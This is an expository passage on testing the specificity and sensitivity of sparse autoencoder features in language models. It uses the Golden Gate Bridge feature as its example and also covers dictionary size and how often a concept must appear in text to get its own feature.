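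The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, rather than from changes in one feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score. Detection was the most stable test overall. Its ICC was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other when the researchers only reworded the descriptions, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew a new random sample of activating examples. The ten features that scored highest on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as they would by chance.

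A low ICC can also mean that the features differ little in quality, so these figures don't prove that the scores are pure noise. Average scores were much steadier. On the smaller model, mean detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text. The average may therefore be useful evidence about a dictionary even when a single feature's score is weak evidence about that feature. Anyone making a claim about a single feature, such as the bridge feature, should repeat the test on several samples.

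### Hard negatives and rare referents

Both detection and simulation need negatives, passages on which the feature does not fire, and researchers usually pick them at random. A random web page is unlikely to mention any bridge, city or monument. The descriptions "suspension bridges", "San Francisco" and "tourist attractions" would therefore do nearly as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge" at separating the bridge feature's top examples from random text. A high score shows that the description has roughly the right subject, but not that the feature is specific to one bridge.

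Hard negatives share something with the referent but are not about it. Each of the following would rule out a different mistake.

| Hard negative | Description that it would rule out if the feature stayed silent |
|---|---|
| The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan | Long suspension bridges |
| The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also red | Red suspension bridges |
| Coit Tower, or the city's cable cars | San Francisco sights |
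| A ship entering the Golden Gate strait in 1849, 88 years before the bridge opened | The phrase "Golden Gate" |
| "She left the golden ring by the garden gate" | The words "golden" and "gate" |

The shipping example is probably the hardest, because it has the right place and the right two words in order, and only the date shows that no bridge is involved.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test with hard negatives that uses human annotators instead of models. Annotators read a description and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all, and chose which one they thought had activated it. This is a good test of whether a description is narrow enough, but it leaves out texts that activate the feature only weakly.

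The number of negatives matters as well as their difficulty. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, although by their own estimate activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Suppose that a detector responds to 95% of passages about its referent and to 5% of all others. In a balanced test with 100 of each, it produces 95 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose that the referent appears in one passage in 10,000, as it might in ordinary text. With $h$ for the hit rate, $a$ for the false-alarm rate and $r$ for the share of passages about the referent, the share of correct alarms is

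$$\frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019$$

In a million passages, there are 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of the alarms are correct. The share is this low because there are now 9,999 other passages for every one about the referent; the detector hasn't changed. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one passage in 10,500. A test with 100 random negatives can't measure a rate that low, because a detector that raises no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of 2% or 3%.

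Sparse features rarely fire on as much as 5% of text. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the roughly 12 million features in use are active on an average token, so the average feature fires on less than one token in 40,000. Even that can be too often for a rare referent. If a feature fires on one token in 40,000 and its referent appears on one in a million, at most 4% of the feature's activations can be on the referent.

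A random sample of the feature's own activations contains false alarms in their natural proportion. In this respect, grading the sample with the rubric measures specificity better than a balanced detection test does. Hard negatives are still useful for identifying false alarms, especially those too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000 activations.

### When the label depends on the dataset

A sample of natural text represents only the dataset it comes from, and a single dataset can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These sentences appeared to share a clear theme, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons,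 such as the directions in a dictionary.

The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along a direction may all concern one subject only because the dataset lacks sentences on other subjects that lie further along it. The researchers recommended testing on several datasets.

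The bridge feature's graded activations came from the same data as the dictionary's training examples, so they don't show whether the feature fires falsely on other kinds of text. The feature also responds to Wikipedia sentences in several languages and to photographs, which makes it unlikely that the label is an accident of one corpus, but the bridge is present in all of those cases. Checking for false alarms elsewhere would require grading the feature's strong activations on quite different text, such as engineering reports or nineteenth-century shipping news.

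Changing the dataset can also reveal a real limit in what a feature covers. For example, a feature for a programming concept may have little to respond to in an encyclopedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores even between the Pile and C4. Both are collections of general text, so a difference in subject can't easily explain the instability.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

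A feature can pass a test of its description without reflecting anything the model has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar control, in which researchers apply the same method to a network with random weights.

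In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and they could not find sensible descriptions for these. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

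The results for larger networks were less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and scored them mainly by fuzzing. The random copies scored noticeably worse than the trained models at the smallest sizes, but the scores were close at the largest. As a further control, they replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The high scores of the random networks therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector.

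In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of these results, one commenter replied that dictionaries for random networks still contain single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe and predict. On this view, the scoring is at fault. Leo Gao, who had worked on autoencoders for GPT-4, made a similar argument and was willing to bet that features from random networks would be much worse.

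Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ of the vocabulary, counted over its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token only has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there become more abstract. In the random copies it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Heap and colleagues accordingly do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score is not enough to show that they do.

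The evidence for the bridge feature is better than a score at showing that the feature comes from training. A network with random weights might well yield a feature for the token "Bridge". But there is no reason to expect it to represent the bridge's English name, its Chinese name and a photograph of it in similar ways. Nothing in the raw inputs connects them, so the connection must come from training. A response to the English name alone would be much weaker evidence.

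A newer control leaves the language model intact and randomises part of the dictionary instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started with random decoder directions and, in one version, kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. Their partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. But the 0.8 limit still leaves room for the decoder to learn, because a unit vector at that limit can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to its starting point. The encoder could also learn freely. The small gap shows that the score is a poor test of whether a dictionary has found the right directions, not that the directions in ordinary dictionaries are random.

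## Checking that the feature fires whenever its referent appears

A feature could fire only on the Golden Gate Bridge and still miss most references to it. To count the misses, researchers need text about the bridge that they found without using the feature's activations, and a representative sample is hard to get.

### Why misses are hard to count

Searching a corpus for "Golden Gate Bridge" finds only passages that use the full name, which are probably the easiest for the feature to detect. Passages written by a language model will often mention fog and sunsets, but perhaps rarely disputes about tolls. A random sample of ordinary text avoids both biases, but it has to be huge to include many references to one bridge.

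Templeton and colleagues said they had more trouble quantifying sensitivity than specificity because they lacked an unbiased sample and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label. Suppose the bridge feature represents the bridge as a sight, and a different feature represents it as a commuter route. If the first feature didn't fire on a traffic report, that would count as a miss under the label "Golden Gate Bridge", even though the feature doesn't represent traffic. A low sensitivity score can therefore mean that the feature is unreliable, or just that its label is too broad.

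### Six sentences and a few pictures

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports only a basic check that its Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, fires when the bridge is mentioned. The test used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Any English in parentheses was deleted, since the feature could have responded to the English name. In all six sentences, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is stricter than requiring the feature to fire somewhere in the sentence, because the average covers every token.

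The feature can't be a detector for one spelling or sound, because the six names look and sound quite different. The Greek sentence spells out the English words in Greek letters, while the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate them. But all six sentences name the bridge and say where it is, as the opening of an encyclopedia article should, and few references to the bridge are as explicit. Even if the six were a random sample of references, detecting all of them would be weak evidence of high sensitivity. A feature that detected only 61% of references would still detect all six about one time in twenty, since $0.61^6 \approx 0.05$.

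The feature's response to pictures is better evidence that it detects more than words. The autoencoder learned only from text, so the link between the words and the pictures must come from Claude 3 Sonnet. But this evidence rests on very few cases. Anthropic's summary shows a single image, and the researchers gave examples without reporting how often the feature fires on pictures of the bridge. We therefore don't know how it responds to the bridge at night or with only one tower in view.

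In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, published two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) tried to measure sensitivity properly for the four features whose specificity Templeton and colleagues had graded. For each concept, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of ordinary text and rate the concept's relevance to each snippet from 0 to 10. With this method, Claude only has to recognise references to a concept rather than invent them in realistic proportions.

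The method found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure the sensitivity of that well-known feature. At 128 tokens each, 160,000 snippets contain about 20 million tokens. If one token in a million referred to the bridge, the sample would include only about 20 such tokens.

The other three features did not fire on most snippets about their concepts, even though the researchers counted a hit if the feature fired on any token. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about nerve fibres that fail to grow through scar tissue, which Claude had given a relevance of 10. Nor did the transit infrastructure feature fire on a question about tunnel-boring machines, or the tourist attractions feature on a description of Angkor Wat.

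For tourist attractions, the dictionary contained a much more sensitive feature, 1M/11480, which responds to the history of tourist attractions and fired on every snippet with a relevance of 9 or more. For brain sciences, the researchers found a feature that tends to fire close to the word "brain", often where the original feature does not. They suggested that a family of features may together cover a broad topic, in which case the sensitivity of one feature is weak evidence of how well the whole dictionary represents the topic. But even with families of features, they could not account for every clear instance.

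The bridge feature may do better than these three, because a single bridge has fewer subtopics for other features to cover than neuroscience does. This is a guess that six encyclopedia sentences can't confirm.

### Word detectors and concept detectors

One can also test sensitivity in stages, using references to the bridge that share less and less with its English name. The examples here are invented.

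| Reference | Example | What a response would rule out | Result for the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | "She photographed the Golden Gate Bridge" | Very little | Fires strongly |
| The name in another language | "Мост Золотые Ворота" | A detector for the English words | Fires in all six languages |
| A description without the name | "The red suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" | A detector for a list of names | Not reported |
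| A picture | A photograph with no caption or signs | A detector for words of any kind | Fires on the published examples |
| An allusion | "Fog hid everything but the tops of the two red towers" | A detector that needs an explicit reference | Not reported |

The stages aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. A clear photograph may well be easier to recognize than a description, so a feature that fires on pictures won't necessarily fire on descriptions. Some features in the same dictionaries, such as the one for Amelia Earhart, do respond to descriptions, but the foreign-language examples that Templeton and colleagues printed for the bridge feature all include the bridge's name.

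Each stage also needs a near miss as a control. For the description, this could be "the grey suspension bridge from San Francisco to Oakland", which has nearly the same wording but refers to the Bay Bridge. The comparison should use the activation at the end of the phrase, because the place names that identify the bridge come last.

If the feature doesn't fire on a description, the model may have failed to work out which bridge is meant. *Before the Word* (2026) describes a way to separate such failures from cases where the model does recognise what is described, using 200 items and three small open models. The method compares the model's internal state after a description with its state for the name. It also copies the first state into a prompt that calls for a name, to see whether this leads the model to the right one. It treats items that the model can name separately from those it can't.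 The method concerns the model's whole state, but the same separation would help with a single feature, because a miss counts against the bridge feature only if the model has recognised the bridge.

Some features with good labels don't fire every time their referent appears. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". The paper measured how well the feature detected the phrase "living room" using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The phrase also activated the feature less in each of 15 other languages than in English, and not at all in French. So this feature is closer to a word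 detector, which its English examples alone did not reveal.

Most features are probably somewhere in between. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, took advantage of the fact that people write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, which share no tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary. For each pair of texts, Karne compared the sets of active features, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index:

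$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The same sentence written in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence within one alphabet gave a slightly lower overlap, 0.54. The overlap between alphabets also rose with model size, from 0.50 at 270 million parameters to 0.65 at 27 billion. These figures come from only 30 sentences and their paraphrases, but Karne's later study, which also tested Neuronpedia's labels, used 300. It compared English sentences with reworded Russian versions, which share neither words nor alphabet, and found an average overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.39 means that two sentences share about eight of them, and 0.13 means that they share three or four.

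Many features evidently respond to meaning. But the overlap of two sets doesn't show which features carry over, so each feature needs its own test. A dictionary could easily score 0.39 even if its "living room" feature fired only in English.

### Measuring sensitivity with generated text

In their test with generated text, Tian and colleagues avoided the problem of broad labels by not using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated the feature, including the ten strongest available, and had it write ten new ones. The feature's score is the share of new passages that activate it. In early trials, when the researchers also included automatically generated descriptions of the features, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

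Most features scored well, but 82 interpretable features fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or less. The language model could have written poor imitations, so human annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Poor imitations therefore don't explain most of the misses.

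Larger dictionaries had less sensitive features. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often features fire, and appeared in all seven types of autoencoder tested. At a given size, dictionaries that allowed more features to be active at once had more sensitive features. One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire in cases where a narrower feature fires instead.

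The bridge feature comes from a dictionary with 34 million features, so this trend suggests that it will miss more often. But the trend may not continue that far, and the method leaves out many of the features most like this one. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and a feature for a single landmark could easily be that rare. They also excluded features that often stopped firing when the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. Together these filters removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

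A high score also doesn't show that a feature detects a concept rather than specific words. If all 15 examples contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the new passages will too, and a feature that detected only those words would score close to 100%. The staged test addresses this weakness, but unlike Tian and colleagues' method, it depends on a person choosing the right concept.

### Features against linear probes

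When every example comes with a correct label, one can measure specificity and sensitivity together. A common summary is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

It is high only when both are high. The invented bridge feature from the first section scores 0.36 if any activation counts as firing, and 0.81 if only activations above half the maximum count.

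*SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space, so its labels are perfect. It matches each autoencoder unit to the known feature it fits best, then calculates specificity, sensitivity and F1. In a separate artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues found that three out of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

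Researchers use text that people have labelled, and compare features with linear probes, because real language models have no list of true features to check against. A linear probe is a classifier that computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, with weights fitted to the labelled examples. An SAE feature applies the same kind of formula before its ReLU, but its weights are trained to reconstruct activations. Thresholding a feature therefore also gives a linear classifier, so the best possible linear probe must do at least as well on the same data. Features could still do better when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data.

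Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage on 113 labelled datasets, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then added these classifiers to a set of ordinary methods, used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, and checked whether the additions improved results on new data.

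Adding SAE classifiers to the set of available methods made the final results slightly worse on average, even with plenty of data, where an SAE classifier was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets. There was also no consistent gain with few examples or very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were false, and often when the test data came from a different source or language. An earlier Anthropic study had found results in favour of features when it used each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using the maximum did help, with features beating probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the probes could also use all the tokens.

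In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a single concept, harmful intent in a user's request. A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on data from different sources. The best single features were much worse, even on the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could fit the training data but generalised less well than the probe. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

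The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Their AUC was about 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but nearly 0.05 lower on data from different sources. The reconstructions were therefore missing some information about harmful intent, which no choice of features could have recovered. The team lowered the priority of research on autoencoders, citing poor sensitivity as one of several reasons.

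It is unclear how much this matters for the Golden Gate Bridge, because harmful intent is a vague concept and most of the 113 datasets concern broad categories. Smith and colleagues noted that SAE classifiers did better on simpler datasets that had one highly relevant feature, as the bridge presumably would. Even so, anyone wanting to detect references to the bridge could collect a few hundred of them and train a probe. Comparing the probe with the feature would also help explain the feature's misses. If the probe caught references that the feature missed, the model's activations must contain the information, and the misses would be due to the feature.

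In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments don't test whether autoencoders break activations down correctly, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse results, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is fair about generalisation, but it doesn't explain why information is missing from the reconstructions.

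### When there are no labels

A linear probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this limit explains most of the disagreement about autoencoders. The negative results all concern concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. In one of them, a comparison on 500 concepts, four other methods beat the autoencoder. The positive results come from searches for unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a news headline.

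Low sensitivity does less harm in such a search. Once researchers have used a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can label the headlines for protest directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. Specificity still matters a great deal. In one experiment that Peng and colleagues describe, a feature for "rabbit" was active after a language model had written the first line of a couplet and before it wrote the second, which ended in "rabbit". If the feature had fired on all animals, its activity would have been poor evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. The evidence would not have been weaker if the feature missed half the mentions of rabbits in other texts.

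Features can also expose problems in the labels. In Smith and colleagues' data, one of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that disagreed with many labels in a standard grammar dataset, often correctly. On the sentences where three language models had outvoted the original label, this feature was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. However, a probe could also identify many of the mislabelled sentences.

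Marks sees the main value in cases where researchers know which concept they want but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as correct, or the answer it predicts the user will consider correct. The two are the same whenever the user is right, so labelled examples that separate them may be hard to find. A commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the data.

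## How common a concept must be to get its own feature

A researcher can test a feature's specificity and sensitivity only if the dictionary has a feature for the concept, and for many concepts it doesn't. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

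They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found, some of which larger dictionaries might extract. Although the gap shows that a missing feature is poor evidence of missing knowledge, it doesn't prove that every borough without a feature has its own direction. The model could identify a borough by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The direction could also be in another layer, since the dictionary covered only the middle one. Because the search was limited to the five most active features on the last token of a prompt, a borough feature that ranked sixth would have counted as missing.

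### The frequency experiment

Templeton and colleagues repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables) to find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature. Each category had 100 to 200 concepts. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and made sure that some were much more common in text than others.

They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The counts are rough because the search includes the verb "lead" when counting the element and misses any name followed by a comma or full stop. For each dictionary, they then plotted how the share of concepts with a feature varied with frequency.

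Elements that appeared frequently in the text almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts in all four categories. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across categories, which suggests that it depends little on subject matter.

This even-chance frequency, $p_{50}$, was consistently slightly lower than one over the number of live features:

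$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}, \qquad N_{\text{live}} = F(1 - d)$$

Here $d$ is the share of the dictionary's $F$ features that are dead, meaning they never fired in the ten-million-token sample. The shares are approximate, so the figures calculated from them are too.

| Dictionary | Total features | Dead | Live features | One over the live features | Mentions per billion tokens at that frequency |
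|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 85 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower because most of its features are dead.

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The curves were S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so the threshold is gradual. Some concepts above it have no feature, and some below it have one. A concept counted as having a feature if a model-written label singled out all or part of it, and the experiment did not test whether these features were specific or sensitive.

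### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

If the rule continues to hold, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is some 85 times as many live features as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has. If 65% of its features were still dead, it would need almost three billion in total.

An autoencoder with 85 times as many features would also need more text. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so increasing both the features and the text 85-fold would take about 7,000 times as much computation. They thought it quite likely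 that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding all of them in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, used San Francisco to illustrate what the dictionary is missing in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The dictionary has features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops there and can answer questions about where streets cross. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which implies at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rare. Claude also knows who Olah is, but the team was clearly far from extracting a feature for him. Olah compared these features to dark matter because they could be the great majority and still be practically impossible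 to find. The argument assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, which is open to the same doubt as with the boroughs.

Very rare features would also be hard to recognise as live. Suppose a feature fires only on its concept, which appears once in 12 million tokens. The chance that a random sample of ten million tokens doesn't contain the concept is about $e^{-10/12}$, or 43%, so the feature would often count as dead even though it works. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%. Real features usually fire on some other text too, which makes them easier to notice, but the 65% may still include some working features for very rare things.

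### Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues suggested, as speculation, that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law. This is the common pattern in which the $n$th most common item in a population is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one:

$$p_n = \frac{c}{n}$$

If a dictionary has one live feature for each of the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these concepts has a frequency of $c/N$. The threshold is then inversely proportional to the number of live features, as in the experiment. The millionth most common concept is a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth. For the threshold to be slightly below $1/N$, $c$ would have to be slightly below 1.

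The explanation requires concept frequencies to follow Zipf's law and autoencoders to learn the most common concepts first. Researchers have since found support for the second assumption in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* gives its 16,384 known features a Zipf-like range of frequencies, with the most common active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. It recommends dictionaries of only 4,096 features because language model dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features they are meant to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 dictionaries of this size and treated them as having learned roughly the 4,096 most common features, which it supported with a plot.

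In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sum of a few directions from a fixed set. They prove that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more of these directions, starting with the most common in its training data. The proof requires a suitable limit on the number of active features, and it allows for broad features that are active whenever a narrower one is.

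They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries mostly keep the common features and add rarer ones, though about 30% of the features lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. On sets of nested concepts from geography and biology, the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 features did best at every level, from the broadest to the narrowest. Even these dictionaries are far smaller than the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the results don't directly test the threshold for a landmark or a borough.

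### Two kinds of frequency

A concept can be rare in the text used to train the language model or in the text used to train the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which kind of rarity matters, because the two bodies of text were so similar that a concept rare in one would have been rare in the other.

Either could explain the result. A language model that has seldom read about a concept may never form a clear direction for it, in which case no dictionary could find one. But even if the direction exists, the autoencoder has little reason to learn it. Suppose that the concept adds a component of length $a$ to the activation vector, on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Leaving it out of the reconstruction raises the average squared error by about

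$$\Delta \approx p\,a^2$$

A concept that appears on one token in 12 million contributes 1,200 times less to the loss than an equally strong concept that appears on one token in 10,000. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) observed this effect in a small artificial test with 32 features, where an autoencoder could reconstruct the rare features badly without visibly affecting the overall error. The paper proposes a measure of error that doesn't depend on how common a feature is.

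The autoencoder's training data clearly matters. The artificial benchmark uses no language model, and its rarest features are almost as strong as its most common ones, with average strengths of 4 and 5 respectively. If autoencoders fail to learn the rare features, the main reason must be that those features seldom appear in the training data.

Anthropic also found that the autoencoder's training data affected which features it learned from Claude 3 Sonnet. The 34M dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal items more broadly, including bombs and recreational drugs. The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the autoencoder's training data. The new dictionary had narrower features, including one for modifying pathogens. The language model was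 the same, so the change must have come from the autoencoder. The result was informal and included no measurements, but it shows that a concept can be missing from a very large dictionary even though the model represents it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found similar evidence. They trained dictionaries for the same model on five different bodies of text, and any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features. None of these studies rules out an additional effect of the language model's own training data. To isolate that effect, researchers could train two language models on texts that mention a concept at different rates, then train a dictionary for each model on the same text.

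### Reaching rarer concepts

Keeping more features alive is one way to capture rarer concepts. When a feature is off, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for improving it. A feature that stops firing on every input usually stays dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of features died when nothing was done to prevent it.

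To reduce the number of dead features, they started each feature's encoder and decoder with the same direction, so that it would detect what it wrote. They also added a second loss, which used the dead features closest to activating to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed, so that those dead features received a training signal again. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size. If Anthropic's rule applied to GPT-4, the threshold would be about one in 15 million tokens.

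The dictionary was still far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens they used to train the dictionary. Across their GPT-4 experiments, training ten times as many features took only about 4.5 times as many tokens, but they pointed out that this can't continue forever, since each feature would have fewer examples to learn from.

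The alternative is to train on text in which the concept is more common. Suppose that a disease accounts for one token in 10 million of general text, and that all its mentions are in the 1% that is medical writing. In medical text alone, it accounts for one token in 100,000. By Anthropic's rule, training only on medical text would then require about 100,000 live features, instead of 10 million, for an even chance that one of them represents the disease.

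Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, took an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma 2B and trained it further on physics text. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics writing and used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text on the web. The resulting features covered considerably more of the rare terms in physics papers than features from a dictionary trained further on general text. A term counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some feature promoted most, so this measures which tokens the features promote rather than what they detect.

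They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed text. In place of the average of the losses $L_i$ on $n$ examples, it uses

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and it approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one, about a rare concept, has a loss of 3. The average is 1.02, so lowering the rare example's loss to 1 would reduce the average by only 2%. With $t = 5$, the tilted loss is about 2.08, and the same change would cut it by more than half. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off between specificity and sensitivity, in which ordinary training gives more specialised features that can miss rare concepts, while training with the tilted loss detects more of these concepts but gives less precise control.

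O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries from the start on 195,000 examples of medical text, about 50 million tokens in total. For Google's Gemma 2 models, these dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones of the same size. They included features for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, both with an F1 score of 1.00 in automated tests. The features listed from a general-purpose dictionary had similar scores but were much less medical, detecting things such as the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

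The scores need some care, because O'Neill and colleagues picked these features as examples, and at least one looks like a detector for part of a word. The feature named "lapse" has an F1 score of 0.97 and fires on prolapses of both the mitral valve and the uterus. Medical text also contains few hard negatives for testing this feature, such as a lapse of memory or a lapsed subscription. A dictionary trained on one subject may therefore be a good way to find a feature for a rare concept, but testing the feature's specificity still requires text on other subjects.

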